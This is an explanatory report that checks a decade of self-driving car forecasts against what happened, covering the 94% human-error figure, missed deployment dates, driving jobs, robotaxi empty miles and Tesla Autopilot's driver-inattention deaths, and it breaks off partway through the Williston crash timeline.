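# How well a decade of autonomous vehicle risk predictions held up

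## What was predicted around 2015, and how a prediction can be scored

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software builds a picture of the road from cameras, radar, laser sensors and stored maps, and uses it to control the steering, brakes and accelerator. *Driverless Dreams* (Stayton, 2015) recounts how, in 1925, a firm called Houdina Radio Control sent an empty car down Broadway in New York while a man in the car behind worked its controls by radio. The technology that people argued about in 2015 owes more to the Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for robot cars organised by DARPA, the US military research agency. Chris Urmson, technology director of the winning team, led the engineering of Google's self-driving car project from 2009.

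By 2015 autonomous cars were on public roads, and many engineers, executives, officials and journalists were making forecasts about them. They warned of crashes, hackers and mass unemployment, and some also promised an end to most road deaths. Enough time has passed to check those forecasts against events up to December 2026, but this is difficult because most forecasters gave neither a date nor a probability.

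### The cars of 2014 to 2016

Google was testing cars that would eventually need no driver. *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (Urmson, 2016), delivered to a US Senate committee, lists a fleet of 33 small prototypes of Google's own design and 23 modified Lexus SUVs in March 2016. The fleet had driven 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode over about seven years and had been in 17 minor crashes. Every car still carried a safety operator, a person employed to watch the automated system and intervene when needed. Google had no product to sell yet, and when an interviewer asked how the cars would reach the public, Urmson answered that the company was still figuring that out (*Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project*, Google, 2015).

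In October 2015 Tesla sent its customers' cars an over-the-air software update that switched on Autopilot, which could steer and change lanes on highways. Fehrenbacher (2015) reported in *These are Tesla’s new autopilot features* that Tesla had by then shipped 60,000 cars with the necessary hardware. That was about a thousand times the number of test cars Google would have the following spring. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the software as a "beta". According to IndustryWeek's *Tesla Cars Can Now (Almost) Drive Themselves* (2015), he advised drivers to keep their hands on the wheel "just in case" and added that in the long term cars would have no steering wheels.

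Both companies' cars went by the name "self-driving" in the press, but a person had a very different job in each. The engineering body SAE International had published a scale for this in 2014, running from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a human could). The table in SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) separates the levels largely by who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong:

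- **Driver assistance (Level 2).** The system steers and controls speed. A human must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. Autopilot belongs here.
- **Level 3.** The system watches the road too, but a human must take over when it asks.
- **Driverless operation (Level 4).** The system does all the driving within set limits of place and conditions, and copes even if no human responds.

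"Level 4" can have a different meaning in documents from this period because the US regulator had its own scale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. Its 2013 *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* defined five levels, 0 to 4. NHTSA's Level 4 meant a car that handles an entire trip with no help, while SAE's Level 4 allows the car to be limited to certain places and weather. Urmson used "Level 4" in NHTSA's sense. The US Department of Transportation adopted the SAE scale later in 2016, as Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports, and SAE's meaning is now the usual one.

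### The dangers people named

Mary Cummings, who ran a robotics laboratory at Duke University, testified alongside Urmson at the Senate hearing of 15 March 2016. In *Testimony of Mary Cummings*, Cummings (2016) supported research on the cars but thought the companies were moving far too fast. She listed drizzle, downpours, standing water, snow and a police officer's hand signals as things the cars could not handle. She also warned that an attacker could use false GPS signals to guide a car off course, and that people might commandeer cars out of malice or for fun. The FBI had already raised the possibility that driverless cars could be used as weapons, and two security researchers had taken remote control of a Jeep on a highway.

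Cummings and Urmson largely agreed about drivers. "We know humans will get in the back seat," Cummings said of people who think their car is on autopilot. Researchers call the milder form of this automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a system that nearly always works. Urmson described it from Google's early tests, in which employees switched on the system on the freeway and then supervised it. Google found that it could not trust people to switch in and out of driving, and said this was why it dropped partial automation in 2013. Urmson also cited a study for NHTSA in which people in partly automated cars took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control.

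The ethical worry concerned split-second choices. Google's interviewer asked Urmson how a car would decide between speeding ahead to avoid a collision and braking and risking a hit. Urmson replied that nobody could program a response to every situation, and that the cars would learn to handle unexpected ones. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues were asking survey respondents a much harsher version of the question, about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers.

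Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Road Safety with Self-Driving Vehicles*, thought that safety might get worse while human drivers and self-driving cars shared the road. Zack Kanter expected self-driving cars to be commonplace by 2025 and to have a near monopoly by 2030, and most big carmakers to be bankrupt by then. His forecast appeared in Quartz as *Autonomous cars will destroy millions of jobs and reshape the US economy*, which Nextgov reprinted in May 2015.

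| Danger | What the source expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive drivers | People supervising a partly automated car stop paying attention and take over too late | Urmson |
| Machine error | Cars fail in bad weather, on outdated maps and at human gestures | Cummings |
| Hacking | Attackers mislead or commandeer cars | Cummings |
| Programmed life-and-death choices | Cars must decide in an instant which risk to take, and for whom | Google (the interviewer's question) |
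| Mixing with human drivers | Safety "might actually worsen" during a long transition, at least for conventional cars | Sivak and Schoettle |
| Job losses | Virtually all of nearly 6 million US professional driving jobs disappear within 10 to 15 years | Quartz |

Of the six predictions, only the job-loss forecast has both a number and a date, so events can clearly contradict it. Kanter offered little evidence for it, though. Cummings and Urmson based their warnings on much better evidence about how machines and people behave, but neither said how many crashes to expect or by when.

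### The promise of safety, and the 94 percent

The reassuring forecasts were just as confident. Musk thought full autonomy might come in "maybe three years". In its *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016), NHTSA judged that widespread deployment of partially and fully automated vehicles was close to feasible. McKinsey was more careful about dates. In *Ten ways autonomous driving could redefine the automotive world*, it considered fully autonomous cars unlikely to be on the road by 2020–22 and put the large safety gains around the middle of the century. It calculated that cutting accidents "by up to 90 percent" would have saved about $190 billion of the $212 billion that crashes cost the US economy in 2012. Lienert (2015), in the March Reuters story *Self-driving cars could generate billions in revenue*, dropped the "up to" and wrote that widespread adoption could lead to a 90 percent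 reduction in crashes.

Much of this optimism rested on the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. Proponents argued that because a computer does not get drunk, tired or distracted, replacing the driver would prevent the great majority of crashes. Urmson used the figure in the Senate and in the Google interview, where he extended it to the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year.

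The 94% figure comes from a two-page statistical summary, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), by Santokh Singh. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 US crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, which was often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the other 2%.

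If a driver enters a badly designed bend slightly too fast, in rain, on worn tyres, and then overcorrects, the critical reason is the overcorrection. The 94% does not count the bend, the rain or the tyres, though changing any one of them might have prevented the crash. Singh warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as an assignment of fault. Singh added that investigators had assessed the vehicles mostly from the outside, so they could easily have missed an internal fault.

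Even if drivers really did cause 94% of crashes, a computer that replaced them would prevent those crashes only if it avoided the same mistakes, and it could also make new ones. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, reviewed more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey to estimate how many a self-driving car would avoid just by seeing better than a person and never being drunk, ill or asleep. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) put the share at about a third. Errors of perception alone accounted for 23% of crashes, and another 10% involved an incapacitated driver. Even that estimate assumed that every vehicle was self-driving and that the sensors never failed.

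Autonomous vehicles could prevent more crashes than the IIHS figure indicates. Most of the remaining crashes involved errors such as speeding or misjudging a gap, and a car designed to put caution ahead of the passenger's hurry could avoid many of those too. The reanalysis shows that the gain depends on how companies build and program the cars, which no one could have determined in advance by counting human errors.

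NHTSA helped to spread the misreading. As Vice pointed out, a page on its website promoting automated vehicles called the 94% a "critical and tragic fact". The agency removed the figure in January 2022, days after public criticism from Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. Homendy told Streetsblog in *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) that the number relieved road designers, carmakers and regulators of responsibility, and that the self-driving industry had used it to say "our car will just fix it".

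### Which predictions to score

The choice of which old forecasts to review can decide the result. This report covers widely cited documents from 2014 to early 2016 that were specific about a danger or a benefit, so it includes assurances as well as warnings. It uses later documents only to check what happened.

No such rule entirely removes the bias from people remembering correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Jalopnik's *Saying That Autonomous Cars Will Kill Millions Of Jobs*, a scornful reply to Kanter, noted at the time that forecasters trumpet their successes and nobody remembers their failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people issue 100 warnings and 20 come true. Years later the public remembers 15 of those 20, but only 8 of the 80 that did not come true. A historian who works from the remembered warnings finds 15 hits out of 23 and concludes that the forecasters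 were right 65% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings recalls pleading with the Senate in testimony weeks before a driver died using Autopilot. Her warning was a good one, but it is easy to find today partly because later events supported it. An equally forceful warning about something that never happened would be harder to find.

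Memory can also err in the other direction, since some failed forecasts, such as flying cars, are remembered as jokes. Old documents can't reveal dangers that nobody wrote about, so those have to be identified from the record of what went wrong. For these reasons, a count of hits and misses among well-known predictions is a poor measure of how good forecasters were in general, and it is more useful to look closely at individual predictions.

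### Four questions for each prediction

1. Did the harm occur?
2. Did it occur by the mechanism that the forecaster described?
3. How often did it occur per unit of exposure? Exposure is the amount of activity in which the harm could occur, here usually miles driven or vehicles on the road.
4. When did it occur, compared with the date the forecaster gave or implied?

The question about mechanism keeps lucky guesses from being scored as correct. If someone warns that hackers will crash cars, and cars then crash because of a software bug, the warning has not come true, even though cars did crash. The distinction also matters in practice, because better security against hackers would not have fixed the bug.

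Google's test records show why the rate matters. The company had to tell California regulators when a safety operator took control of a car. Fortune (2016) reported that Google replayed these occasions in simulation and found 13 in which the car would otherwise have hit something, and that the car would have been at fault in 10 of them. According to Urmson's breakdown, relayed by Robohub (2016), 8 of the 13 happened in about 53,000 miles of driving in late 2014, and 5 in about 370,000 miles in 2015. The count fell by less than half, but the rate fell about elevenfold, from 15 per 100,000 miles to 1.4.

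### Probabilities, and words that avoid them

Forecasters who state probabilities can have their work marked more exactly. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. Another is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

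Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

If a forecaster gives each of five harms a 20% chance and one of them happens, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for that harm and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 for each of the other four. The total is 0.80, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who gave all five a 90% chance would score 0.65, and one who gave them all 50% would score 0.25. The 20% forecasts were perfectly calibrated but did not distinguish the harm that happened from the others. A better-informed forecaster who gave 80% to the harm that happened and 5% to each of the others would get a better score of 0.01.

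None of the six predictions in the table included a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them without guessing one. Sivak and Schoettle's "might actually worsen", for example, could be read as a 10% chance or a 60% chance. If safety did not worsen, the first reading would give a score of 0.01 and the second 0.36. The phrase also doesn't specify what counts as worse (deaths, injuries or all crashes) or over which years. "Up to 90 percent" is similarly vague, since any reduction from nothing to 90% fits it.

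In January 2015, Sivak and Schoettle had hardly any data to support a numerical forecast, and a made-up number would have been no improvement. Their forecast is too vague to score as a probability, but their paper gave reasons for doubt, and we can still check whether those reasons were sound.

### What an empty record can show

Often the thing to explain is that nothing happened. By March 2016 Google's cars had killed nobody. How reassuring was that?

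By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if there are zero events in N miles, the true rate is below about 3/N per mile, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving N miles without an event is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So if the rate were higher than 3/N, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no events in N miles.

For Google, N was 1.4 million miles, so 3/N is about 2.1 deaths per million miles, or 214 per 100 million. The human benchmark, the estimated rate for human drivers on comparable roads, was roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles for the United States as a whole. Google's record of no deaths was therefore compatible with any death rate from zero to nearly 200 times that of human drivers.

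The same rule also gives the number of miles self-driving cars would need to drive without a death to show that they were as safe as people. Cummings quoted an estimate of 275 million miles from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which fits the rule, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At the 10,000 miles a week that Google reported in mid-2015, driving that far would have taken about 530 years. New York's taxis, which by Cummings's figure covered two million miles in a day and a half, would have needed about seven months.

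The rule applies only when the count is zero, so it matters what people count. Cummings told the senators that Google had advertised two million miles "accident free", while Urmson reported 17 minor crashes at the same hearing. Seventeen crashes in 1.4 million miles can be converted directly to a rate of about 12 per million miles.

The rule also assumes that the miles are all alike and that they test the car on its own, and neither was true of Google's miles. The company kept changing its software, so many of the 1.4 million miles were driven with software it had since replaced. The miles also tested the car and the safety operator together. In the 13 incidents that Google reported to California, the operator took over before the car could hit anything, so none of them is counted among the 17 crashes.

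## Late arrival: deployment dates and the harms that depended on mass adoption

Some of the harms people predicted around 2015 could only happen if driverless cars became common. A few hundred test cars cannot put millions of drivers out of work or fill a city's streets with traffic. To score those predictions, we need to know when people expected the cars to arrive and when they arrived.

### The industry's dates

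In September 2016, John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in *The Third Transportation Revolution* that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. He also expected every Lyft ride to be autonomous within ten years, according to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016). Castor, in a slide presentation on Lyft's plans, gave a figure of one billion autonomous rides a year by 2025.

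A month before Zimmer's promise, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, told a Silicon Valley audience that the company would be mass-producing fully autonomous vehicles in five years, "driver not required" (Gritzinger, 2016, *‘Driver Not Required’ by 2021, Ford Says*). In its press release, which Electrek (2016) reprinted, Ford described a slightly narrower plan to build a high-volume Level 4 vehicle for ride sharing.

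Other forecasts came earlier, including a 2013 report by the bank Morgan Stanley, cited in The New York Review of Books. In a 2021 retrospective, Gizmodo Australia collected several more forecasts, including one from the Chinese technology company Baidu.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2013 | Driverless cars have 100% of the market | 2026 | The New York Review of Books |
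| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Baidu sells driverless cars to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Gizmodo Australia |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Ford mass-produces fully autonomous vehicles | 2021 | Gritzinger |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides are autonomous | 2021 | Zimmer |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Private car ownership nearly ends in major US cities | 2025 | Zimmer |

All five predictions failed. Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota for $550 million in 2021, the year in which most of its rides were supposed to be autonomous (Diana, 2021). According to a report quoted in Diana (2021), Uber's cars still could not go more than half a mile without human help when the company sold its own division. Ford gave up on Argo AI, the start-up it had backed, in 2022.

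Elon Musk repeatedly predicted when self-driving cars would arrive. In 2013 he said Tesla would be making them by 2016 (Rinehart, 2024, *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*). In the autumn of 2014 he said the technology was five or six years away. By December 2015 he had cut this to "approximately two years", though he expected regulators to need at least another year (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). In April 2019 he said there would be "over a million robo-taxis on the road" in a year or so (quoted in Pushing Pixels, 2020, *Any day now*). In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his new promise of unsupervised driving in Texas that year. In June 2026, *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (CleanTechnica, 2026) described a continuing debate about whether the software in customers' cars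 was still only Level 2.

Musk told Korosec, "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," and talked about the billions of rare situations that a car has to cope with. He still thought thousands of people could deal with them in two years.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist long sceptical of the industry's deployment promises, kept a chart of forecasts that executives had made public by March 2017. Brooks revisited the chart in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (2023) and found that every forecast whose date had passed was wrong.

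A few companies' predictions were much more accurate. Honda said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, and missed by about three months. Gizmodo Australia also quotes a 2017 McKinsey prediction that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, in specific places and for specific uses, and that validating them might take years because the systems had to handle so many uncommon situations. The prediction was right about the date and the form of the service. Google rarely gave dates in public, but Korosec wrote in 2015 that it hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020, and it met that date.

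### The sceptics' dates

Many people thought at the time that the optimists were wrong. Gomes (2014) argued in Slate's *Google self-driving car* that everyday driving would take a level of machine intelligence that was many years away, "if ever". The doubters had good evidence, much of it from Google. Google's Chris Urmson volunteered a list of the car's limitations to MIT Technology Review for *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014): the car could not drive itself in 99% of the country, could not go out in snow or heavy rain, and would drive straight over a gaping pothole.

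Specialists were cautious too. Organisers of a July 2014 conference asked the 500 experts attending when they would let a fully robotic car drive their children to school. More than half said 2030 or later, a fifth would wait until 2040, and about one in ten would never do it. MIT Technology Review's *Urban Jungle a Tough Challenge for Google’s Autonomous Cars* (2014) describes the survey and adds that several of the experts would not have been surprised if self-driving cars stayed confined for decades to places like construction sites and campuses. John Leonard of MIT stood by a prediction that he would not see a self-driving taxi in Manhattan in his lifetime.

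The people who said "never" were also wrong. The project Gomes wrote about now carries paying passengers in many American cities, with nobody at the wheel. Gomes was right about what the car could not do in 2014, but a taxi company can open before its cars can handle every road and condition. A car that can handle only 1% of the country can support a business if that 1% includes a large city. The company can map the city, keep its cars inside the boundary and take them off the road in bad weather. This is Level 4 automation, and it got too little weight from both the executives who promised a car for everyone and the writers who predicted no car at all.

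The more moderate sceptics' predictions have held up fairly well. A car that can drive anywhere, in any weather, without help is still not on sale in 2026, so those who said such a car would take decades may yet be right. Leonard's prediction also stands for now.

### What arrived, and when

In 2015, Google's project gave a blind man, Steve Mahan, a driverless ride through Austin. The project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. On 8 October 2020, Waymo (2020) announced that it was opening its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public. Rinehart counts Waymo as the first company to do so. The service started with more than 300 minivans and an area of about 50 square miles, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*.

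Growth was slow at first and then fast. Waymo reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October it was in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). That month Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), about five times the area it had opened with in Phoenix.

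Waymo's fleet stood at about 4,000 cars in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). That is roughly 13 times the 2020 fleet. Bloomberg estimates reported in September (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*) put more than 1,200 of the cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 each in Nashville and Dallas. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). These targets deserve some caution, given how earlier ones in this industry fared.

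Tesla is much further behind. *無人計程車最大風險是駭客* (林, 2026) reports that at the start of September 2026 Tesla had 420 autonomous cars registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs, against Waymo's 988. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, had just begun carrying passengers in parts of Austin. In 2019 Musk had said that such a car was "probably two years" away, so it arrived about five years late.

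Herger asks in a headline whether Waymo now gives four million rides a month. If it does, that is 48 million a year, less than a twentieth of the billion rides Lyft had planned for 2025.

### How a wrong date distorts the score

A forecast of total harm has two parts:

Expected harm = exposure × harm per unit of exposure

A forecaster can be wrong about the number of vehicles or about the harm each one causes, but the public sees only the total harm. Suppose two forecasters in 2016 both expect 500,000 driverless trucks on American roads by 2026 (the numbers are invented). One is alarmed and expects each truck to eliminate two jobs, for a total of one million. The other is relaxed and expects nearly every truck to still need a person on board, so that only one job is lost per thousand trucks, for a total of 500. If 200 trucks arrive and each eliminates two jobs, 400 jobs are lost. The relaxed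 forecaster's total is much closer, even though the alarmed forecaster was right about the harm per truck.

| | Trucks | Jobs lost per truck | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed forecaster | 500,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Relaxed forecaster | 500,000 | 0.001 | 500 |
| What happened | 200 | 2 | 400 |

The alarmed forecaster predicted 2,500 times too many job losses, but only because the forecast overestimated the number of driverless trucks by that factor. Its estimate of how each truck would affect employment was exactly right. The relaxed forecaster came close to the actual losses because two errors nearly cancelled. That forecast overestimated the number of trucks by a factor of 2,500 and underestimated the jobs lost per truck by a factor of 2,000. If the other 499,800 trucks arrived, its prediction of total job losses would be too low by a factor of 2,000.

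A forecaster worried about job losses could have made the forecast conditional, saying that about a million jobs would disappear if there were 500,000 driverless trucks. With 200 on the road, that claim has not failed because it has not been tested. It would fail if 500,000 trucks were deployed and those jobs remained.

However, the harm per vehicle may change as the numbers grow, so the first 200 trucks are not necessarily a fair sample. A haulage company that cannot find enough drivers will probably put its first driverless trucks on the routes it cannot staff, where they displace nobody. "The condition hasn't been met yet" is also a very convenient excuse for a failed forecast. Forecasters who gave a date should be held to it, so Zimmer's forecast for 2021 failed regardless of what happens to Lyft in 2035.

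### Driving jobs

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016) contains the best-known official estimate of job losses. In it, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million US jobs. The Council started from about 3.7 million driving jobs and guessed what share of each type was at risk. The share was 80 to 100% for heavy truck drivers but only 30 to 40% for school bus drivers, presumably because children would still need supervision. The Council did not subtract new jobs the technology might create, and it set no deadline, noting that the changes could take years or decades.

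This makes it very different from Zack Kanter's 2015 claim that virtually all of nearly 6 million professional driving jobs would disappear within 10 to 15 years. The Council was in effect forecasting how many jobs the technology could do if it matured, while Kanter was also predicting when the jobs would disappear.

Truck-driving jobs have not disappeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers on payrolls in 2015 and about 2 million in 2024. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, October 2026) reported that businesses were complaining of an acute shortage of drivers. Employers complain of shortages in most years, so this is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with mass displacement.

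Aurora, which Urmson runs, now operates driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. It had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*), about what four or five long-haul truckers cover in a year. In the second quarter it lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million. It plans to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of 2026, and one haulage company, Hirschbach, intends to add 500 in 2027 and 2028 (CFi.CN, 2026, *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*). California did not allow even testing of heavy autonomous trucks until August 2026, and the Teamsters, the main truckers' union, are suing over the rules (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

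A human driver must rest after 11 hours, so a generous assumption is that one driverless truck does the work of three people. On that assumption, 200 trucks replace 600 drivers, or 0.03% of the total. Eliminating even the Council's lower figure for heavy trucks, about 1.3 million jobs, would take around 450,000 trucks. Roush, which fits Aurora's system, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Producing 450,000 trucks would take 450 years at that rate, or about nine if output doubled every year. The timing depends almost entirely on the growth rate, which forecasters in 2016 got most wrong.

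Automation is further along in taxi work. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Assuming a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, that is the work of about 4,500 full-time drivers. Drivers have lost less work than that, because some passengers would not otherwise have taken a taxi. The loss is also hard to see in employment statistics, because many ride-hailing drivers are part-time and would lose hours and income before they lost a job.

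The Council's estimate remains untested. Kanter's forecast that self-driving cars would be commonplace by 2025 has failed nationally, and his job forecast, which runs to 2030, is extremely unlikely to come true. Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told 林 that it may be another 20 years before driverless cars make more than half of the trips in many US cities. Even with mature technology, she said, factories can build only a limited number of cars, regulators have to agree, and people take years to replace the cars they own.

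### Traffic

Forecasters disagreed about whether autonomous vehicles would ease traffic or worsen it. The New York Times said they could pack roads up to eight times more efficiently, a claim that Governing's *Why the Autonomous Car Might Never Happen* repeats with some scepticism. Others worried about cars driving around empty. Fagnant and Kockelman's *The travel and environmental implications of shared autonomous vehicles* (2014) simulated a city with a shared driverless fleet and found that each car could replace about eleven ordinary ones but would increase the distance travelled by up to 10%.

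The packing claim is untested because it applies only to roads where nearly every car is autonomous, but a small fleet is enough to measure the rate of empty driving. Hubbard calculates that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. That is 92 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger. The extra driving is far more than 10% when a robotaxi replaces a trip in the passenger's own car, but much smaller when it replaces an Uber, since human drivers also cruise between fares.

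The rate may well fall. Hubbard suggests that Waymo had been adding cars faster than it gained customers and moving them into new areas, and both are problems of a growing fleet. For now, the rate has little effect on traffic, because Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, less than 0.05% of all driving in the state.

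## Tesla Autopilot: the warning that drivers would stop paying attention

Driver inattention could become a problem before mass adoption, as soon as ordinary people could buy a car with automated driving features. Tesla had already sold tens of thousands of cars that could run Autopilot when it switched the system on in October 2015. Researchers had been warning about automation complacency for decades. Their warning was probably the best-supported prediction about self-driving cars at the time, and within months drivers began dying in the way it described.

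### What researchers already knew

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a problem with automated control rooms. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But people are bad at watching a machine, and operators who rarely do the job by hand are out of practice when they have to take over.

Norman (2016) applied this argument to cars in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, a summary of a paper he had written with Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins. He thought automation was most dangerous when it was nearly complete. A driver has to stay alert if the car needs help every few minutes, but will probably be thinking about something else if it needs help only once in six months. Norman estimated that a driver needs 10 seconds or more to notice and understand a problem. A car at 60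 mph travels about 900 feet in 10 seconds.

Cummings (2016) attached an article to her March 2016 Senate testimony, *Hands Off*, that she and Jason Ryan had published two years earlier. Much of the article's evidence came from airliners. In 2009 the pilots of Northwest Flight 188 left the autopilot to fly, got absorbed in a conversation, opened their laptops and overshot Minneapolis by about an hour. They realised only when a flight attendant asked when they would be landing. The article also cited experiments in which people in highly automated cars paid less attention to the road, used their phones more and were slower to brake in an emergency.

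The comparison with aviation probably understated the danger. Pilots are highly trained and, at cruising altitude, may have minutes to work out what has gone wrong, while drivers have little training and sometimes less than a second. Norman had to correct one of the 2016 paper's examples, though the argument did not depend on it. The paper had described a 1988 Airbus crash as a struggle between crew and automation, but the captain had deliberately flown the plane too low and too slowly.

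The most relevant evidence came from the Google trial that Urmson described to the Senate. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) recounts that in autumn 2012 the company lent self-driving Lexuses to employees outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention constantly, and knew a camera was filming them. One of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reported that other test users had napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, said the company decided to drop the feature a couple of days after the nap.

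Google did not publish how many volunteers took part or how often they misbehaved. By 2017 it had a commercial reason to criticize partial automation, which its competitors were selling. But according to Krafcik, the company had originally seen a highway system as a quick way to get a product on the market, so the finding was unwelcome when Google made it. The volunteers also had better reasons to behave than customers would. If they stopped watching the road within weeks, there was little reason to expect buyers, who would not be filmed, to do better.

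### Tesla's answer

Tesla thought that delaying partial autonomy would lead to more deaths. In July 2016, its *Master Plan, Part Deux* argued that partial autonomy, "when used correctly", was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" out of fear of bad press or lawsuits. This is a strong argument if the premise is true.

In International Business Times' *Tesla Autopilot to remain in beta until it is ten times safer*, Musk said Tesla called the software "beta" partly to make drivers less complacent, and would drop the label once Autopilot was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle. Each time a driver switched Autopilot on, the car displayed a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel.

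Tesla gave its statistical evidence in a statement of 30 June 2016 about the first known Autopilot death (reprinted by WRAL TechWire). Customers had driven just over 130 million miles with Autopilot on, while vehicles of all kinds in the United States averaged one death every 94 million miles. Tesla called the data "unequivocal" that Autopilot improved safety when used with driver oversight.

One death is too few to show whether Autopilot was safer than average, as a comment quoted in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles* (2016) pointed out straight away. The standard 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. Over 130 million miles, that is 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The US average was about 1.1, so Autopilot's death rate could have been anywhere from one-fiftieth of the average to four times the average.

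The count was probably wrong as well. In January 2016 a Tesla had driven into a street sweeper on a motorway in Handan, China, killing the Tesla's driver, Gao Yaning. Tesla said at the time that it could not tell whether Autopilot was on, because the crash had damaged the car's transmitter. Chinese media later reported that Tesla had accepted that it was on. Including Gao's death, there were two deaths in 130 million miles, or one every 65 million, which is worse than the average Tesla had chosen for comparison.

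Tesla's claim also covered only Autopilot "when used correctly", and the researchers predicted that people would not use it correctly. A driver who watches the road constantly while the car steers may well be safer than one who steers without help, but we can infer little from that about the drivers Google had filmed.

### Williston, Florida

The death of Joshua Brown, aged 40, on 7 May 2016 prompted Tesla's statement. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the most detailed account. Brown was driving a Model S on a divided highway near Williston, in clear weather, when an oncoming truck turned left across his path.

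| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:55 pm | Brown sets off from Cedar Key |
| About 4:30 | He slows almost to a stop, then switches the automatic steering back on |
| 4:34:21 | He sets the cruising speed to 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone |
| About 4:36:02 | Each driver could first have seen the other vehicle |
| 4:36:12 | The car hits the side of the trailer at 74 mph |

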